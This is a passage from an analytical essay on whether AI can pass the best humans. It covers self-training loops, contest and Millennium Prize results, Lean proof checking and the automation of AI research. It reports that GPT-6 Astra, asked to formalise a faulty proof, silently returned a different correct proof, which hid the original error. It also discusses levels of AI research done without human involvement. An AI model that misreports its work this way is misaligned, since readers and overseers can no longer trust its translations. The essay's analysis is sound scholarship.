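5. Run a control that spends the same computing power on ordinary training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a loop as collapsing if its error is significantly larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give. This is a stricter test than comparing each generation with the one before.

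After every round, the developers should then measure:

- the score on outside problems that never enter the loop, marked by a check that the training doesn't use
- the error on rare cases, separately from the average
- the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts, and how many different approaches it uses
- p, φ and ψ on the newest and hardest tasks
- the gain per round and its cost

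The change in gains from one round of training on self-generated data to the next indicates how far the model is likely to improve. If each gain is half the previous one, performance approaches a ceiling, which may be above or below the level of the best human.

The other measurements can show why a loop stalls. Suppose that a model writes mathematics problems and a vote decides which of its answers to keep. In the first round, 40% of the answers are wrong, and the vote keeps 90% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. p* is about 0.67, and three-quarters of the selected answers are right. By the fourth round the problems are harder. Now 65% of the answers are wrong, and the vote keeps 70% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. p* falls to about 0.54, and only 39% of the selected answers are right. The model is now training mostly on its own mistakes, and further rounds will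 make this worse. But if the developers replace the vote with a proof checker that rejects every wrong answer, the same model can go on learning from the 35% it gets right.

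## Where learned systems have already passed the best humans

If a trained neural network does a demanding task better than the best people, that is direct evidence against a barrier at human level. By late 2026 there were several examples in mathematics and programming. These are more informative than the victories in Go because most of them came from general-purpose language models. But until recently the leading language models did worse than ordinary people at some tasks, and they still fall short of skilled people at open-ended research.

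### Contests

At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 programming problems. The best team solved 11. Under the same time limit, OpenAI's models solved all 12 and a Google model solved 10. The contest's own system checked the solutions against hidden tests.

Two months earlier, the best people were still ahead. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, but several teenagers got full marks. The same month, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI model in a ten-hour contest run by the Japanese site AtCoder, in which contestants look for the best answer they can find to a problem too large to solve perfectly. In December, a system from Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder contest of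 this kind against about 800 entrants, at a cost the company put at about $1,300.

Contests limit time but not computing power, so a system could win on speed alone. Problems that have been open for decades are a better test of quality.

### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Tier 4, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, falls between contest mathematics and research because its problems are research-level but have known answers that a program can check. The nearest human comparison comes from easier FrontierMath problems. In 2025, Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours for 23 of them. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved 35%. People with several weeks for each problem would have done much better, so the comparison partly measures speed.

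On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model produced 372 groups of results on open problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. The success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems and the budget. In a fixed-budget run on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved two.

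A score of nine per cent is remarkable on problems that specialists had left unsolved. One result concerned the Riemann hypothesis but did not prove it. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that for a human the result would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Software has checked many of the proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported.

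The most famous results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. Three of the others bear on the objection:

- **Navier–Stokes.** These equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is enough to settle the official problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result that needs no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it.
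- **Yang–Mills.** The first part of this problem asks whether the theory behind three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. OpenAI claimed a proof on 26 October, and a committee of five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November. The second part, about the masses of the theory's particles, remains open.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis.

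According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

A system that solves an open problem has done something nobody had done before, but someone might have been about to do it. Alessandro Maria Masullo, for example, had been writing his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. His draft runs to more than 900 pages, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it is far from ready by Masullo's own account. If he can repair it, the AI-assisted proof will have come before his by months or years.

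### What a proof checker can establish

The proofs of these three problems use Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that software can check step by step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but someone still has to check that this theorem is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers did this within a day. The proof is 17 million lines long and builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks:

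1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

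The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not reach it. This is much stronger verification than a company's announcement. The Clay institute had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

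OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as both a Lean proof and a paper in ordinary mathematical English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. At one point OpenAI's paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean proof uses five and a different infinite sum. Elsewhere the two reach different bounds by different arguments.

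An AI that translates a proof into Lean can hide an error in the original. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof based on the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

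Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. The mismatch therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that the system solved the problem. But readers can't rely on Lean when they study the paper to learn why the theorem is true.

The Yang–Mills committee published a Lean proof of about a million lines and confirmed that the statement it proves matches the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI's 1,147-page written proof remained private and that the committee members said publicly that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Alpöge also admits that he is not an expert in the parts of his proof that Claude worked out. These cases confirm that a proof checker still works when a proof is beyond human skill, so people can be sure of an answer that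 none of them could have produced or can yet explain.

### How much of the work the systems did

People contributed to all three results, to varying degrees. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and "far outpaced me", as he put it in a note quoted by Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Alpöge is one of the ablest mathematicians of his generation, so the result is better evidence of what he and Claude can do together than of what Claude can do alone.

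An earlier attempt suggests what Claude could do with less help. In August, Anthropic announced a partial result that Claude had found after being asked to prove the whole hypothesis. Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches, while its human supervisors did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said then that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis. The proof three months later doesn't contradict him, since he was judging only those approaches, but it shows that the failure of one line of attack is weak evidence about the limits of the method that produced it.

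For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a larger role for the system. OpenAI's staff assigned versions of the problem to groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages. They gave the agents the system's own solution to a related problem and passed the most useful insights from group to group. About 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

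The agents also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. The pair had used infinitely many layers to build a flow that reaches infinite speed, but the force it required was not smooth. The remaining step was to make that force smooth. The Yang–Mills proof also builds on earlier work, by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

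Witten's remark suggests that a system might succeed by doing a great deal of competent work, without thinking better than the best mathematician. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do about a century of one agent's work, so by the standard set earlier, the system should be compared with an organisation of people. But thousands of mathematicians had worked on fluids for decades without finding the missing step.

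The October manuscripts are less spectacular than the famous proofs, but they are stronger evidence that an individual system can do mathematics that specialists in the field had not managed. Nearly all of them came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, so neither a group of agents nor a human collaborator explains them.

These results also count against the objection from opacity, because further training was enough to improve an opaque network that was already this capable. OpenAI had been training its model only since 28 August, and during the Navier–Stokes effort it replaced the agents' model with a further trained version.

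### Where the same kind of system falls short

The skill of these systems is uneven even within mathematics. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and described one of their own three September papers as "AI slop". One team cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, judges that AI has now overtaken humans in mathematics. This is reasonable for proving theorems already stated, but good mathematicians are still better at explaining a proof.

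Other tasks are easy for people. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and how to win. People can solve all the games, but when the test appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that shows a model each situation, stores what has happened so far and passes on its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats the score from it as the fair one for comparing them. By that score GPT-6 Astra was still behind people, but with the better harness it had almost caught up.

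Which score to use depends on whether the question is about the model or about everything its owners can build around it. The extension premise is about what people can build, so the higher score is relevant to it. The objection from opacity also doesn't cover the harness, because that part of an AI system is ordinary software that engineers can read and redesign.

*OSWorld* (2024), by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, tested computer use with tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a program checked the computer afterwards. Computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models have since passed the students on these fairly short tasks, but they still fall short on longer ones when only complete success counts. By that standard, a form with nine of its ten fields filled in correctly is a failure,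 though it may get 90% under partial credit.

The most important shortfall is in research that doesn't start with a precise question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are very few, the researchers may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have appeared since. The result still shows that agents could carry out every technical step without producing research that experts would accept.

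OpenAI's agents also still need people. In September the company announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

### No single human-level stage

Language models were never about as capable as an average person all round, whereas in Chalmers's argument AI reaches that level first and passes the best human soon afterwards. In September 2025 they beat the best student programmers but did worse than students at everyday computer tasks. Six months later they could hardly play games that ordinary people can work out.

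The two stages can still be defined if each ability has its own dates. Let aᵢ be the date when AI matches the average person at ability i, and bᵢ the date when it passes the best person. On a strict reading, AI reaches human level when the last ability catches up with the average, and becomes AI+ when the last ability passes the best:

delay = max(bᵢ) − max(aᵢ)

The dates in this table are invented.

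| Ability | Matches the average person | Passes the best person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Year 2 | Year 5 |
| Unfamiliar games | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Practical judgement | Year 10 | Year 30 |

Human-level AI arrives in year 10, when the system has been better than every mathematician for five years. AI+ arrives in year 30, so the delay is 20 years. If the table left out practical judgement, human-level AI would arrive in year 6 and AI+ in year 8. The slowest ability determines the delay, so fast progress in mathematics shortens it only if it speeds up progress in other abilities.

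The strict reading may be too demanding, since no person is the best at everything. A system could be more intelligent than any individual and still lose to a few specialists in their own fields. But a system with only average judgement would be hard to call AI+, however good it was at mathematics.

This unevenness does not refute the extension premise, but it changes what evidence is needed to support the premise. People have already extended machine learning past the best humans in mathematics and programming, and human level was not a general barrier to neural networks. Chalmers's conclusion about intelligence as a whole requires the same to happen in the fields where AI is weakest.

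### Fields without a quick check

Mathematics and programming have reliable ways to check answers, which the research that experts rejected lacked. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

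These views are compatible, because nobody can conclusively test a wedding plan in advance. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, which a program computes, fits Yudkowsky's claim. But a verifier alone does not make a task easy for AI, since the games also had one in March, when models could barely play them.

The lack of superhuman results in other fields is only weak evidence of a barrier, because experts who mark by their own opinion can't reliably recognise an answer better than their own. The rejected research papers were probably just worse, but reviewers could also have rejected a brilliant paper on an unfashionable idea. The AI beat the experts at persuasion, where researchers could measure the effect directly.

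Researchers could get better evidence by mixing results from AI systems with results from people, hiding which are which, and checking years later which ones others had confirmed or built on. This test would not depend on experts recognising superior work immediately, but the models tested would be out of date long before it ended.

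## Using human-level AI to find a better method

Chalmers suggested that even if the method that produces the first human-level AI can't be extended beyond human level, that AI could help people find one that can. He had brain emulation in mind, but the idea could also apply to machine learning. Suppose reinforcement learning carries AI past the best humans in mathematics and programming but stalls in fields where nobody can quickly check an answer. The resulting systems might still be good enough at AI research to help find a method that works in those fields.

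To reach AI+, human-level AI has to find only one method of building AI that surpasses the best human. An intelligence explosion requires more, because every generation of AI must find further improvements. Some strong objections to an explosion therefore do little to weaken the case for this fallback.

### What the search requires

The AI has to be good at research, which Chalmers's definition of human-level AI does not guarantee. Neither an average person nor a faithful copy of that person could design a new learning algorithm, at least without years of study. A laboratory would do better to copy a gifted computer scientist, or to train a network that is unusually good at AI research. Chalmers noted that even a system far below human level overall could in principle start the process if it could design systems better than itself, but he did not think it obvious that such a system would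 ever exist. Today's models have uneven abilities, which makes such a system easier to imagine.

Running many fast copies of a competent researcher also helps, because they can test many more ideas than the original. Suppose people working without AI would need 60 years to find an extendible method. If AI doubled their pace, they would need 30, which is within the decades that Chalmers allows.

A human-level AI does not need to understand how it works to find a better method. People invented the transformer without understanding how their own brains handle language, and an opaque network can likewise work on designs quite unlike its own. It can improve a training recipe by trial and error, as human researchers already do. Opacity is therefore a weak objection here, because nobody has to understand or edit the first AI.

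Using human-level AI to find a better method only works if some method can be extended beyond human level, so it fails if humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence. Researchers also need a way to tell that a new method is better. This is easy if the method is meant to produce better mathematicians, but if it is meant to produce better practical judgement, they might find the right method and not notice.

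### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI:

- At AL0, people work without AI.
- At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic then says that Claude "leads" the work.
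- At AL5, AI finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

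The fallback does not require AL5, because people can keep choosing the problems. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Such figures are still the company's own estimates, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

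Anthropic describes a smaller overall speedup than the rise from 1% to 26% might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. It concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked an important possibility, that AI could speed up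 research substantially before it automated all of it.

OpenAI has published less. In July 2026 it announced that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean growth from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, found almost no public data on the share itself. The figure also measures computing use rather than discoveries. Like the hundredfold figure, OpenAI's claim to have an "automated research intern" rests on the company's own measurements.

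### Improvements that AI has found

A new algorithm is better evidence than a staff survey, because outsiders can check it. Ord mentions an early example, a faster way of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in a neural network. The standard method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method from 1969 takes 49. In 2022, DeepMind's program AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, but it works only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

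AlphaTensor could only search for matrix multiplication algorithms, so an AI can contribute to AI research without being near human level in general. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is more flexible. Language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score the results. AlphaEvolve made one component of the training software for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened overall training time by about 1%.

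These discoveries made computation more efficient but didn't make any model more intelligent. Copies of Claude came closer to what the fallback requires, because the training method they used to beat two human researchers on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem changed how a model learns. According to Winsome Marketing, the copies took 800 hours in total and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result shows that AI can find a better training method for a precise target on small models, which is still far from discovering something as important as the transformer.

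AI's record on research skill is similarly mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of developers' own test reports, models generally beat people who are given between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. These results suggest that AI can already usefully help search for improvements to a known method, but they are much weaker evidence that it could find a new one.

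### Whether the remaining ideas are too hard to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything, while the remaining ones are deeper and more wary. He cites agricultural research in developed countries, where spending rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991 but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from whoever studies it. He grants that they would have one advantage, which is that they can hold large amounts of knowledge more easily than human researchers, who have to spend more and more time learning what others have already discovered.

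Diminishing returns threaten a long series of discoveries much more than the first one. Suppose that each new method takes twice as much work as the one before. If the first takes 10 years at a constant pace, the second takes 20, the third 40 and the tenth 5,120. We shouldn't expect an intelligence explosion at that rate, but the first new method still arrives within a decade. If it leads to AI more capable than the best human, the extension premise is true.

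Thorstad's point supports a better objection to the fallback. Researchers turn to the fallback only after they have failed to extend the existing method, so they have probably tried the obvious alternatives too. The first new method may then be one that researchers have already failed to find for 50 years. A new method, however, often makes further improvements easy again, as the transformer did, because nobody has tried the obvious ways to improve it. But researchers have to find the method first, and past research productivity is weak evidence of how long that will take.

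Adding more AI researchers may also bring diminishing returns. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, predicts that repetition and waste will grow as developers add agents and computing power, so progress will be roughly linear. Linear progress would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but it would be enough for the fallback if it produced the required method within a few decades.

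Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach the opposite conclusion from Thorstad. In their economic model, automated research makes up for diminishing returns because advances in one field speed up research in others and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. The simulation shows that automation can outweigh diminishing returns, but it assumes full automation of software research, so it isn't evidence that such automation is near.

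### More researchers or more intelligent ones

Even a correct prediction of explosive growth in AI research might not imply AI+. Ord points out that many recent models, including the one by Davidson and colleagues, describe growth in efficiency or labour instead of intelligence. A common equation is

growth in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power produces.
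- L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity.
- λ measures how much researchers get in one another's way. If λ is ½, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress.
- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

If AI does all the research, L equals the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

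With constant computing power, growth runs away if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3, so doubling A multiplies its yearly growth by about 2.5.

But when A rises tenfold, the same data centre can run ten times as many AI researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. It could produce billions of human-level researchers without producing AI+ by Chalmers's standard.

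Ord thinks such models may understate what would happen, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, as the fallback requires. A labour explosion would make success more likely by allowing many more attempts, but a model that includes only efficiency can't predict whether any of them will succeed.

### Slow steps and missing steps

The limit that Thorstad describes for processes that can run only partly faster applies to research too. Suppose that AI can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of the time, but not the rest. If the faster steps go s times as fast, the speed of the whole process is multiplied by

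1/(0.1 + 0.9/s)

The table applies this to a search that would take people 60 years.

| Speed of the steps that AI can accelerate | Speed of the whole search | Length of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.8× | 33 years |
| 10× | 5.3× | 11 years |
| 100× | 9.2× | 6.5 years |
| No limit | 10× | 6 years |

The search still takes six years, however fast the AI is. This is a serious objection to the expectation that progress will accelerate without limit, but the fallback still works because six years easily counts as "soon". The tenfold limit on the speed-up would matter if people alone needed thousands of years, because the search would then still take centuries.

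Anthropic has met this kind of bottleneck in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of it. The formula also helps explain why reports of AI's usefulness differ so much. Staff who answered a survey in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, yet the company does not think its research has doubled in speed. Both could be true if the tasks that go four times as fast used to take less than two-thirds of the time. With exactly two-thirds, the overall speed-up is

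1/(1/3 + (2/3)/4) = 2

Thorstad's arithmetic assumes that the remaining tenth of the work eventually gets done, however slowly. If that tenth includes an idea that neither people nor the AI would ever have, speeding up everything else achieves nothing. The most likely missing ability is research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at this. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers at AI research decisions 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than starting a new line of research, and experts rejected the papers that agents wrote from only an open question.

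### Computing power for experiments

AIs that do research need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments, including training runs whose weights did not go directly into a public product. If experiments are the bottleneck, thousands of additional AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

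For example, suppose a laboratory can run only 1,000 experiments a year and 2% of them lead to an improvement, which gives 20 improvements. If AI raises the number of proposals from 1,000 to 100,000, but the new ones are no better and the laboratory picks among them at random, it still gets 20 improvements. If AI can pick out experiments with a 3% chance of success, the laboratory gets 30, so here good judgement about what to test helps more than having many more proposals.

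Economists have tried to measure how much extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The shortage would be worst for the kind of discovery the fallback needs, because the most important advances of the past decade showed their full value only in large networks. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Such growth would depend on automation reaching the slow steps, and better software alone can't produce more chips.

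Politics could also limit the supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If such opposition ended the search, it would count as a defeater and would not refute the extension premise. A search that failed because no company could afford the experiments would be harder to classify, since Chalmers allowed that a lack of resources might mean that people never had the capacity.

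### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Their condition is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

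They estimate the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

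To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and appeared in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. They then take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported as an upper estimate. Spread over 16 points, it gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. A separate METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would mean only about 4% a point.

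These numbers are rough, and the gain per point has probably been rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper called the calibration very loose. They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold still helps. At 9% a point, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes research about 0.59% more productive, which eventually leads to a further improvement of 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on. The total approaches 2.4%, so the feedback more than doubles the original gain before it fades. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes another model, in which the feedback is 0.7 and runaway growth needs more than 1. In that model, fully automating AI research still produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year, without any additional computing power.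 That much progress could be enough to find one new method.

But the first factor in the condition comes from years in which researchers kept improving neural networks. If research had stopped improving machine learning, that factor would be close to zero, and making researchers more productive would not restart progress. The calculation is therefore better evidence about extending machine learning than about replacing it.

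Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in narrow abilities that are easy to test, such as programming and mathematics. AIs that do research might become very good at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at major breakthroughs. However, an AI trying only to raise a benchmark score might come across an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm might be able to learn from the few slow and ambiguous results available in fields like management or medicine, whereas current training methods need thousands of quick ones.
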